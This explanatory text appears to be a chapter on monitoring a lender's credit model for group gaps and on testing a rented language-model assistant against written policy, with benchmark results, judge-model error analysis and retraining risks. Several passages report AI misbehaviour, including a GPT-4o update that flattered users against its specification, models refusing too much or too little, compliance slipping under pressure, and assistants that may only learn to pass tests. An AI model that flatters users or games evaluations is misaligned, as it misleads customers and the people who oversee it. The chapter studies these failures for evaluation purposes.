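| Design | Alarm goes off when | Average delay if the gap jumps to 13 points | Average delay if it jumps to 30 points |
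|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day windows, judged separately | Gap exceeds 24.3 points | 200 days | 2 days |
| Weekly windows, judged separately | Gap exceeds 16.5 points | 80 days | 7 days |
| Monthly windows, judged separately | Gap exceeds 12.4 points | 45 days | 30 days |
| Weekly CUSUM, slack of 1 point | Total exceeds 10.5 points | 40 days | 7 days |

Short windows are best for detecting a sudden fault, such as a broken data feed that makes the model refuse half of group B, while long windows are better for detecting a modest, lasting change. Weekly CUSUM detects both well, so it is a sensible default for the lender, perhaps with a two-day check for very large gaps. The windows should not overlap, or CUSUM will count the same excess more than once.

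For a small group, the lender can end each window after a fixed number of applicants instead of a fixed time, which keeps the precision of the estimates roughly constant. About 200 women over 60 from group B apply each month, so a window of 2,000 applicants would take ten months, and it would be wrong to describe the group as monitored monthly.

The limit should come from the requirement, as a judgement about acceptable harm. The alarm level should come from an *alarm budget*, the number of false alarms that staff can investigate properly each year. If the lender checks five pairs of groups on four measures each month, it has 20 monitors. With 95% intervals and every true value at its limit, they would produce about six false alarms a year. Reducing the total to one a year would mean allowing each monitor one false alarm every 20 years on average. The approval gap would then have to exceed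 13.3 points instead of 12.4 to raise an alarm, and a 13-point gap would take about 74 days to detect on average, up from 45.

The lender can divide the total number of false alarms it allows unequally among measures. It could allow more for approval gaps, where delay affects new applicants every day, and fewer for minor measures that mostly repeat the same information. It should also drop measures that nobody would act on.

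Betting tests divide the budget by splitting the starting wealth. Testing five groups for any difference at all takes only four comparisons, each between neighbours in a list, because if all neighbours are equal, all the groups are. This shortcut fails when the requirement permits a gap. Four neighbouring gaps of 9 points could add up to 36 points between the first and last groups, so the lender would have to compare every pair.

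### A fixed limit or the model's own past

A fixed limit shows whether the model meets its requirement, so it can catch a model that was already unacceptable at release, like the nine that Narla's monitor flagged almost at once. But it would miss a rise from 3 points to 8, which may be the first sign of a fault.

Comparing the model's results with its own past results can catch that rise, but the starting gap counts as normal. In KAISEN, the baseline equalized odds difference was about 0.2, and the monitor would not have raised an alert while the difference stayed at that level. The lender should therefore enforce the requirement with a fixed limit and use the comparison with past results as an early warning.

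The baseline needs enough data to keep its error well below the slack. For the lender, eight weekly windows give a typical error of 0.9 points, which is nearly as large as the 1-point slack. If there is no reliable baseline, other methods can look for a change from one unknown level to another, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes.

The baseline should also stay fixed until someone records a reason to change it. If the software compared each month only with the one before, the gap could widen by half a point a month, from 9 points to 15 in a year, without setting off an alarm.

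## Testing a language-model service against written values

Suppose the lender rents a language model from a supplier to answer customers in free text on its website. The model doesn't approve or refuse anyone, so it has no selection rate to compare between groups. It can still do harm by quoting the wrong fee, leaving out a warning, or helping some customers less than others. The lender's rules for the model are written in prose, and two very different answers may both follow them. The supplier may also change the model while the lender's own software stays the same. Because US bank guidance on models leaves out generative AI, the lender has to design its own tests.

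It can do so in six steps:

1. Split the value statement into clauses that an answer can keep or break.
2. Look for clauses that conflict, and decide which one wins.
3. Write ordinary and hard test cases.
4. Grade the answers, using people or a *judge model*, which is a language model that grades another model's answers against a written rule.
5. Check the grader against people.
6. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, the policy or the *prompt* (the lender's standing instructions to the model).

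### Splitting the statement into clauses

Choosing what to value is a separate task. Suppose the lender has already settled on "We give every customer clear, honest help, and we look after people in difficulty." Its staff turn this into six clauses:

| Clause | When it applies | What the answer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks about a loan | Give the rate, fees and total cost correctly |
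| 2 | A customer asks which loan to take | Explain the options without recommending one |
| 3 | A customer mentions trouble paying | Offer the hardship team before discussing a new loan |
| 4 | A customer asks about an account | Check identity before revealing anything |
| 5 | A customer asks for a certain format | Keep to it |
| 6 | Always | Give the same help whatever the customer's name or group |

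Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) use much the same form, a condition and a duty, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They split OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how the company wants its models to behave, into 405 such rules.

Many official rules cannot be tested against a model's individual answers or actions. For *BMMS* (2026), Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 published documents, including financial conduct rules, AI laws and the specifications that two AI developers wrote for their own models. A panel of three language models classified only 489 of them as rules that a single answer or action could keep or break. The share was 68% for the developers' specifications but 25% for financial conduct regulation, because most regulation applies to the firm. If a lender copied its regulators' rules into a test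 suite, most of the tests would cover its staff and records rather than the model.

Extraction also introduces errors. An expert who checked a small sample of extracted rules found that 94.6% matched the original text, but that extraction tended to drop qualifiers. If "do not discuss discontinued loans unless the customer has one" becomes "do not discuss discontinued loans", the grader will count some correct answers as violations.

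### When clauses conflict

Suppose a customer asks, "Just yes or no: is the £500 loan free if I repay it within a month?", and it is free only for new customers. Clause 1 requires the model to state that condition, and clause 5 forbids it. The lender has to write down that clause 1 takes priority. Otherwise the grader decides which clause applies, perhaps differently each time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes the same problem in training, where conflicting principles leave a lot of discretion to whoever ranks the model's answers.

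Even carefully edited documents contain conflicts. Xie and colleagues had a language model search the Model Spec of 18 August 2026 for pairs of rules that no single answer could satisfy. The model had to describe a concrete situation, show that both rules applied, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which software will then process. One rule requires translating without comment, and another requires pointing out false premises.

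The search cost about $56, so a lender could afford to repeat it after each policy change. People still have to check the results, because most of the reports were wrong. Simpler prompts that gave a model the full document and asked it to find conflicts produced 25 reports, none of them valid. The search covered only rules of equal authority, because the Model Spec has a "chain of command" that resolves conflicts between levels of authority.

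Researchers can also look for faulty rules by finding questions on which models disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between two values, and put them to 12 models. The answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the questions. The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five answers broke the spec on 1.1% of randomly chosen questions, but on 5.1% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. The rules may be impossible to follow when five quite different answers all break them.

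Disagreement between models is less direct evidence than a conflict in the text. As Xie and colleagues point out, outsiders don't know which version of a specification a model was trained on, so models may disagree because of their training. Models may also all resolve a real conflict in the same way, leaving no disagreement to find.

### Ordinary and hard cases

Ordinary cases show whether the assistant follows a clause when nothing makes that difficult. OpenAI's test suite, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, consists mostly of such cases. It has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, and compliance ranges from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The suite averages fewer than three prompts per clause, so it gives a broad picture but can't establish whether a model reliably follows any particular clause. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores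 too seriously, because the scores don't account for how important each clause is or how often it matters in use.

Hard cases are of two kinds. Some look forbidden but are allowed, and catch an assistant that refuses too much. Others disguise a forbidden request, for example as a hypothetical story. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, generated both kinds for eight simulated organisations, each with lists of permitted and prohibited subjects, for a total of 5,920 questions. Seven models handled plain permitted requests correctly at least 97% of the time, and permitted requests that looked forbidden 80% to 97% of the time. They correctly refused only 13% to 40% of plain forbidden requests and 3% to 20% of disguised ones. (The abstract wrongly gives the 13–40% range for the disguised requests.)

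These refusal figures probably exaggerate the problem, because COMPASS counts a response to a forbidden request as correct only if the model declines to give a substantive answer. If a customer asks the lender's assistant which loan to take, and it explains both loans without recommending either, it has followed clause 2 but would fail under this scoring.

A customer's question often involves several clauses. For example, "I've lost my job. Which of your loans would cover my rent?" involves the first three. A good answer offers the hardship team first, then gives the costs if the customer still wants them. Refusing outright would be as wrong as recommending a loan.

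Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested how models handle combinations of policy rules, using a system called COPAL. They generated 30 imaginary companies with 882 policy rules between them and wrote 900 questions, each involving at least two rules. For each question they wrote a "handling contract", a list of what the answer must include and avoid. Nine models answered every question, which gave 8,100 judgements. The overall error rate was 33.1%, and rates for individual models ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

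Five of the models also answered simpler versions that involved one rule at a time, and got only 2.4% to 4.2% of them wrong. Length does not seem to explain the difference, because the longest combined questions were barely more difficult than the shortest. For seven of the nine models, the hardest combinations were the ones that required a check first, as clause 4 does. The models often gave the right information before making the check.

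COPAL selects questions that are likely to trip a model up. In a smaller trial, the error rate was 32% on questions from COPAL's full method and 4% on questions from a language model that was given only the raw policies and asked for questions involving several rules. The 33.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often customers get a bad answer. The researchers' audit of 1,000 real conversations from one company's chatbots is a better guide. Human labellers found errors in 9.4% of the answers that involved one policy and 29.0% of those that involved several. Nearly half the conversations involved several policies.

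### The grader's mistakes

People can grade a few hundred answers, but a lender that repeats its tests after every change will need a judge model to grade most of the answers. OpenAI's grader receives the specification, the conversation and a short note on what counts as compliance in that case. It scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. To check the notes, the researchers wrote sample answers, had people label them, and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts.

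A judge can apply a rule's wording in a way that defeats its purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in three developers' published rules. One statement requires the model to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR is the way to prevent the harm in that situation.

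Their main measure is how often a developer's model follows the developer's rules, as judged by that same developer's model. The rate was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. For Google, they used 23 rules from a 2022 research project. The researchers present this measure as a minimum standard, which is sensible because a company has little reason to dispute its own model's judgments. But a model may miss the same problems when judging its answers as it did when writing them. The researchers also deliberately varied the prompts from easy to hard, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

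The choice of judge can matter more than the difference between two models. Liu and colleagues had people label 200 answers and compared several judges with them:

| Judge | Share of errors missed | Share of good answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with the handling contract | 30.4% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the full list of policies | 73.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 44.7% |
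| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 11.8% |

Telling the judge exactly what to look for helped far more than giving it every policy. When the lender writes each test case, it should therefore list what the answer must include and avoid.

A company can run a small judge model on its own computers, which keeps customer data in-house. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested six open models on 225 requests to a company's AI system. Each model had to decide whether a request broke one of nine policies written for the test, and which one. The best result was 55.1%. Approving every request would have scored almost as well, since 52.9% of the requests broke no policy.

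BMMS shows how judge error affects a score. It puts four prompts to a model for each rule: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and one that applies pressure. A compliant answer counts as 0, a marginal one as 0.5 and a violation as 1. Rules phrased as "must" have a weight of 5 and those phrased as "should" a weight of 1.5. If a model breaks a "must" rule in one prompt out of four and a "should" rule in two, its score is:

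1 − (5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.5) ÷ 6.5 = 0.69

When Rhodes and Singer regraded stored answers with two other judges, one model's score differed by as much as 0.22 between judges, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. GPT-4o's rate of breaking OpenAI's firm rules in the regraded cases was 35% with the original judge and 22.5% and 42.5% with the other two. A lender can therefore use such scores to choose between suppliers, but a release gate with a fixed limit might pass or fail the same assistant depending on the judge.

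On the full set of prompts, GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the firm rules in OpenAI's Model Spec at least once. Two Claude models broke 0% and 9.1% of the firm rules in Anthropic's specification. Part of the difference comes from the documents, since both Claude models did much worse on OpenAI's rules than on Anthropic's. GPT-4o was also released well before the version of the Model Spec used in the test. On a subset of the prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's firm rules 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

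### What a clean result proves

Suppose the lender tests clause 3 on 300 independent cases and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%. If the assistant has 20,000 conversations a month that involve the clause, a rate of 1% means 200 violations. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the lender would need about 3,000 clean cases.

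The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 cases are 30 rewordings of each of ten situations, and the assistant handles all versions of a situation the same way, the lender effectively has ten cases, and ten clean cases rule out only rates above 26%.

Suppose a judge model grades 10,000 answers, of which 1.3% are violations. It catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the good answers.

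| | Answers | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 130 | 104 |
| Good answers | 9,870 | 197 |
| Total | 10,000 | 301 |

The observed rate is 3%, more than twice the true one, and about two-thirds of the flags are false. If the lender knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (3.01% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 1.3%

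The correction is unreliable when violations are rare. If the lender estimated the 2% from 200 good answers, four of which the judge flagged, the real false-flag rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%, and the true violation rate from zero to about 3%. A safer method is to have people read all 301 flagged answers and check a random sample of the others for missed violations.

The same formula shows that a judge can also make a model look better than it is. COPAL's main judge missed 30.4% of errors and wrongly flagged 4.7% of good answers. If those rates hold for all 8,100 judgements, the true error rate is about 44%, rather than the measured 33.1%.

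### Whose rules the public tests use

Most public tests don't use an ordinary company's policies, because companies rarely publish them.

| Test | What it measures | Whose rules |
|---|---|---|
| SpecEval, by Ahmed and colleagues | Whether models follow developers' rules, by the developers' own judges | Real, from three AI developers |
| Model Spec Evals, by Guo and Wolfe | Whether OpenAI's models follow its specification in everyday cases | Real, from OpenAI |
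| BMMS, by Rhodes and Singer | Compliance with any written policy, with and without pressure | Real, from 11 published documents |
| COMPASS, by Choi and colleagues | Whether a chatbot answers permitted requests and refuses forbidden ones | Simulated, for eight organisations |
| COPAL, by Liu and colleagues | Whether a chatbot can follow several policies in one answer | Generated, for 30 companies, plus smaller checks on real chatbots |

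COPAL's smaller checks include tests of three American cities' public chatbots. The researchers used the cities' published instructions to write 30 difficult questions for each chatbot, and the judge found errors in 44 of the 90 answers. An earlier project, *Alignment Studio* (2024), trained an IBM model on the company's real Business Conduct Guidelines and illustrates the effect with example answers. The lender can use any of these methods, but the published scores cannot replace testing its own clauses with its own prompt.

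### Changing only the name

To test clause 6, the lender needs *paired tests*, in which it sends the same message twice and changes only the customer's name or another sign of their group. Suppose it does this with 1,000 messages about borrowing and checks whether each answer mentions the cheaper of two loans. In 900 pairs, both answers mention it or neither does. In 62, only the answer to the customer with a typical group A name mentions it, and in 38, only the answer to the customer with a typical group B name does. The gap between the groups is (62 − 38) ÷ 1,000 = 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of √(62 + 38) ÷ 1,000 = 1 point, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

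Language models generate text partly at random, so some answers would differ even if the name stayed the same. These differences favour neither group on average, and the lender can measure them by sending some messages twice unchanged. It should also use many names for each group, because a single name may also suggest a customer's age, class or nationality.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 OpenAI study, compared ChatGPT's answers to users whose names suggested different sexes or ethnicities. A judge model detected harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in about 1% for some tasks with older models. Its ratings matched human ratings more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial ones, so the racial results are less certain.

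Tests of hiring show that the direction of a bias can differ between systems. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan had language models match CVs to job descriptions, and found that the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons. A year later, Karvonen and Marks gave chat models realistic details about the employer, and found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The lender therefore can't assume that any bias in its assistant will disadvantage the group people expect. The size of the bias can differ too, as it did in the mortgage tests in *Hidden in the Reasons*.

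Other paired tests vary the political slant of the question. In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any bias. An estimate this low depends heavily on how much bias the grader misses.

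*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale, using about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on controversies from Wikipedia. In each pair, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes one side, and the other asks it to explain why it believes the opposite. A judge model scores each pair of answers from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and the average is converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o 25 and GPT-5's chat version 19. Refusing both prompts earns full marks. Claude Haiku 3.5 did this in 15% of pairs, which helped it get the highest score, 69.

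VAL-Bench doesn't use any organisation's policy, and a model can be consistent and still have bad values. A low score may also mean only that the model argued the side it was told to argue. A more useful version for the lender would ask the assistant why a short-term loan is a good idea and then why it is a bad one. The emphasis may differ, but both answers should give the same costs and risks.

### Version numbers and silent changes

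On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. The company also changed some default behaviours, updated the chain of command, and retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

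A test written before that date may therefore check a rule that no longer exists. SpecEval, for example, graded models against a rule that refusals should usually be one sentence long. Someone has to check whether that rule still applies before using the test again, and do the same for the five conflicts found in the August version.

An automatic comparison of the two texts would not settle these questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found many passages moved or reworded but judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The lender has to sort its tests by whether the rule behind each one is unchanged, reworded, or removed.

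OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec, and its announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links to the dated text. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said that it would stop writing a blog post for each update and would keep the versions in a public repository.

The lender should number its own policy in the same way and store these details with every test result:

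- the versions of the policy, the test cases and the prompt
- the supplier's exact model version and settings
- the version of any documents the assistant looks things up in
- the judge model and its instructions

If the score then falls from 95% to 90%, the lender can see what changed. The drop may have come from a stricter judge, with no change in the assistant.

Some changes never appear in the lender's records. Ahmed and colleagues cite research showing that suppliers may serve compressed versions of a model without disclosing it. They also describe an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users more, contrary to OpenAI's specification. The lender can use its contract to ask for a fixed, dated version and notice of changes, but it should also run its own checks.

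The lender can send the assistant the same 500 questions every night. If the assistant normally passes 97% of them, the result has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a fall to 94% would be hard to explain by chance. A rise in serious violations from 0.1% to 0.5% would add only two failures a night on average, which is hard to detect in one night's results. To detect such a rise, the lender can add up the results over many nights, as it does with CUSUM for the approval gap. It should grade the answers with a judge whose version it controls, because an unannounced change to the judge could look like a change to the assistant.

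### Reading real conversations

Customers ask things that no test writer thought of, so the lender also needs to examine live conversations. A random sample shows how common violations are, while a targeted sample contains more of them because staff look where they are likely. OpenAI's targeted method, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluations.

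Combining the two samples without adjustment gives a misleading rate. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 20,000 conversations mention trouble paying. Reviewers read 200 of these and find 12 violations, then read 200 of the others and find one. The raw rate is 13 out of 400, or 3.3%. But the rate is 6% among the 1,000 and 0.5% among the other 19,000, so the lender should expect about 60 + 95 = 155 violations, or 0.8% of all conversations. The 0.5% figure is based on a single violation, so it is very uncertain.

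People tell a lender's assistant about illness, divorce and debt, and few expect a stranger to read it. In Liu and colleagues' audit, the company removed names, account numbers, phone numbers, addresses and other personal details before anyone labelled the conversations, and left out any conversations that were still too sensitive. The researchers told the labellers not to guess who the customers were, and published only totals. The lender can follow the same steps, limit who has access, and delete the text once it has the results. An outside company that runs the judge model also receives the conversations.

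If names are removed from customers' questions, the lender cannot see whether the assistant treats real customers differently because of their names. The lender can partly address this by inserting invented names into the anonymised questions and using them in paired tests. This keeps the questions realistic without revealing who asked them. The tests do not cover other signs of a customer's group, such as dialect or a mention of a religious holiday, unless reviewers mark and vary those too.

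### Whether passing tests shows a stable value

An assistant that passes all these tests may only have learned to follow certain rules in situations that resemble the tests. If so, it could stop following them when a customer rephrases a request or pushes harder. There is some evidence of this in BMMS, where GPT-4o's compliance score was 0.21 lower under pressure than for direct requests, though two Claude models did slightly better under pressure. Rhodes and Singer also defined a measure of whether a model still follows a rule when a request is reworded, but did not run it. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett distinguish reproducing an organisation's decision policy from merely reaching the same conclusions, and found that models differ widely in how well they reproduce the policy.

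The lender has promised its customers certain behaviour, so it doesn't need to prove anything about the model's inner values. It can test the behaviour under many conditions. If the assistant still offers the hardship team when customers are angry, joke about their debts, write in another language or mention the problem only in their tenth message, it is less likely to have merely learned to pass the test. Samples of live conversations then show whether the behaviour continues with real customers.

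This reply works only for situations reasonably close to those the lender has tested or sampled. A stable value would matter most in other situations, where no clause applies and nobody has written a test. The lender can reduce how often these arise by limiting the assistant to a few subjects and passing everything else to staff. It can also publish which clauses it tested, under what conditions and with what results. However, it has no grounds for telling customers that the assistant shares its values.

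## Responding to an alarm and updating the model

Suppose the lender's monitor reports that group B's approval rate has fallen from 51% to 46.5%, while group A's is still 60%. The approval gap is now 13.5 points, above both the 10-point limit and the 12.4 points at which the monthly check raises an alarm. The head of lending, who answers for this requirement, works through six steps:

1. Confirm the data, because the fall may come from a broken feed or a broken monitor.
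2. Limit the harm while nobody knows the cause.
3. Find the cause.
4. Choose a remedy that fits it.
5. Retest the service with the remedy in place.
6. Repair past decisions.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that most published methods for handling drift go straight from the alarm to retraining. If faulty data caused the alarm, the new model learns the fault.

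### Confirming the data and limiting harm

Sadeghian and colleagues propose a system, RAR (Retrain-Alert-Rollback), that continuously checks incoming data. It looks for features whose average or spread is far from normal, too many missing values, and values that never change. These checks need no outcome labels, so they work on the same day. In tests they caught 99.9% of blatantly corrupted cases but only 0.5% of subtly corrupted ones. For example, an error that swapped applicants' incomes would leave the average income unchanged. The lender's staff should therefore also compare a few dozen recorded applications with the original documents.

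The model now refuses about 90 more people in group B each month than before, so the lender can't wait for a full investigation before acting. It can send refusals close to the cut-off to loan officers, who should reach their own view before they see the model's decision. The review should cover both groups, since giving only group B a second look could count as disparate treatment.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a committee in Taiwan that reviews automatic fairness alerts once a month. Its 13 members include an ethicist, a legal adviser and an elected representative of the nurses whose shifts the software assigns. Such a committee can choose a remedy well, but the lender's model makes 10,000 decisions a month, so someone also needs the authority to limit harm between meetings.

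### Finding the cause: more people apply online

The data turn out to be sound, so the lender splits group B's figures by how people applied.

| | Applicants before | Approved before | Applicants now | Approved now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 1,200 | 684 (57%) | 600 | 342 (57%) |
| Online | 800 | 336 (42%) | 1,400 | 588 (42%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,020 (51%) | 2,000 | 930 (46.5%) |

Neither channel's approval rate has changed. The share of applications through branches fell by 30 percentage points, and the branch rate is 15 points higher than the online rate, so the overall rate fell by 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points, which is the whole drop. A new fault in the model would normally have moved the rate in at least one channel. To rule out two changes that happen to cancel, engineers can run a stored set of old applications through the live model and check that every score is unchanged.

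*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes a similar case at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which used a model to predict suicidal behaviour. In the first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136 because the hospital had started to use the model on a much broader population. Among the kind of patients it was originally used on, the number was 22.

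Finding no new fault in the model does not make the lender's result acceptable. The requirement concerns whether people in group B can get ordinary credit, and 90 more of them now fail to get it each month.

The split also reveals an older problem. Suppose three-quarters of group A apply through branches, where the model approves 62% of them, and the rest apply online, where it approves 54%. Group A's overall approval rate is then 60%. The gap between the groups is 5 points in branches and 12 online. The online gap was above 10 points all along, but it was obscured when online and branch applications were counted together.

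Suppose the 600 people who now apply online are the same ones who used to visit a branch. Branches approved 342 of them and the website approves 252, so 90 people lost a loan because of how they applied, perhaps because branch staff used to help them list all their income. The lender can test this by inviting a random sample of refused online applicants to complete the form again with staff, and then rescoring them. If many pass, the form needs fixing. If few do, the new online applicants may be less likely to repay, and approving more of them could do harm.

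### Choosing a remedy

| Response | For | Against | In the online example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Can start at once and use facts the model lacks | Slow, and officers may copy the model or add their own bias | Sensible for refusals near the cut-off |
| Earlier version | Quick, with known test results | Helps only if the newer version caused the problem | Unlikely to help |
| Changed cut-offs | Quick, with no retraining | More defaults if the scores were right | A lower cut-off for all online applicants, if the form makes scores too low |
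| Retraining | Can learn a new relation between applications and repayment | Needs outcomes, and may widen gaps | Premature, since nothing suggests that this relation has changed |
| Withdrawal | Stops the model's harm | The replacement may be slower or less fair | Possible for the online service alone, if the form can't be fixed soon |

Changing cut-offs by group brings the legal and practical problems already described.

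Sometimes the only available response is to withdraw the model. Hospitals that license a model may have no right to adjust it, so if it drifts they can only pause it and report the problem to its owner. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model that staff temporarily disabled after its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. People who rely on a model need to know that it is off and what to use instead.

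How cautious to be about retraining depends largely on how burdensome it is compared with wrong predictions. Sadeghian and colleagues compared a retraining policy called RAR with other policies on 13 streams of data. RAR retrains only if it has detected drift, has enough outcome labels and has measured a real loss of accuracy. It then tries the new model on a fifth of cases before using it for all of them. When one retraining was counted as equivalent to five wrong predictions or fewer, policies that retrained often usually did best. RAR clearly beat all three of the alternatives of constant retraining, retraining after every drift alarm and doing nothing on only four streams. It did so only when one retraining was counted as equivalent to at least about 40 to 240 wrong predictions, depending on the stream.

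A lender's retraining includes validation and legal review, so it probably belongs at the expensive end. But the study measured accuracy and cost, not gaps between groups. RAR's procedure also requires waiting for outcome labels before retraining, during the small trial and during the full one. If repayment takes a year to judge, these waits would add up to more than three years. The lender would have to rely on approval rates and early missed payments instead.

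Some updates don't require full retraining. Recalibration, for example, adjusts a model's predicted probabilities without rebuilding it. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared update policies over nine years. Retraining once and recalibrating twice cost 73% less than retraining continually. Under that policy, the model had a 64.1% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 66.1% under continual retraining.

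### What updating did to group gaps in veterans' surgery

The best long-run evidence on updating and fairness comes from American veterans' hospitals. Davis and colleagues used records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients. They trained three random forests on cases from 2013, without race as an input, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

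Each model had two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013. The other had a monitor that tracked calibration across the whole population and, when it got worse, selected the mildest recalibration that would help. Neither the monitoring nor the recalibration took groups into account. The death model was recalibrated twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

Overall accuracy and calibration declined in all three original models. Updating stabilised calibration, but it restored overall accuracy only for readmission. The effects on group gaps varied much more:

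| Gap | Original model | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Restored it to near its initial size |
| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Reduced the widening |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Left it alone |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap remained |
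| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Left it wider than in the original model |

In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. The calibration gap narrowed because predictions for men became less well calibrated, while those for women stayed about the same. Updating the model helped men more than women, which widened the calibration gap again. Judged by that gap alone, the model looked fairer when it was not updated.

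The accuracy gap is also misleading. In the first test, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of pneumonia cases it caught was about 18 points lower for women. When an illness is rare, a model can be accurate for a group mainly by predicting that its members will stay well.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level than usual. About nine in ten patients were men, and only some racial groups were large enough to analyse. The updates only recalibrated the models, so the results don't show what full retraining would do. The study also measured the quality of the predictions, not their effect on patients. Its main result is still a warning that an update can improve a model overall while leaving any particular gap better, worse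 or unchanged, so the lender has to check each gap.

### How retraining can keep people out

The surgical data recorded patients' outcomes whatever the model predicted. A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the people it approves, so some of its model's errors last longer than others. If the model overrates certain applicants, their loans go bad and the next version can correct the error. If it underrates them, the lender rejects them and never gets the repayment data that would reveal the error.

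Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove with an example that retraining can reinforce a model's mistake even when the population never changes. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, but the model approves only the one in ten who has a certain feature, such as a long credit history. Every borrower in the new training data therefore has the feature and repays, so retraining makes the model rely on the feature as heavily as its settings allow. If the lender knew everyone's outcome, retraining would produce a model that ignored the feature and approved everybody.

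Small groups are especially likely to lose approvals because of chance defaults. Suppose 30% of a small subgroup's borrowers would default, and the lender makes ten loans to the subgroup before each retraining. If the retrained model stops approving the subgroup when at least five of those ten loans fail, bad luck alone has a 15% chance of causing this at each retraining and an 86% chance of causing it within 12 retrainings. The lender then makes no new loans to the subgroup that could correct the model's estimate. With 100 loans before each retraining, bad luck would almost never make half of them fail. Real models usually keep more history than the latest batch of loans, which slows the process down.

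Retraining automatically after every drift alarm increases the risk of a bad result by chance, and many of the alarms are false. In simulations by Sadeghian and colleagues, software that retrained after every alarm did so three to eight times as often as RAR before any real change had begun.

Other fields have the same problem. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically how software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates, because officers record crime where they patrol. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so the next version learns only from native speakers. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that a retrained model can become more useful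 overall while its bias grows.

Retraining also relies on recent trends continuing. In the southern suburbs of Cook County, Illinois, Liu found that prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. A new valuation model learned from those prices, but the boom stalled in 2023, and the model set values too high where prices had risen fastest. In Chicago, prices in fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same model set values there too low.

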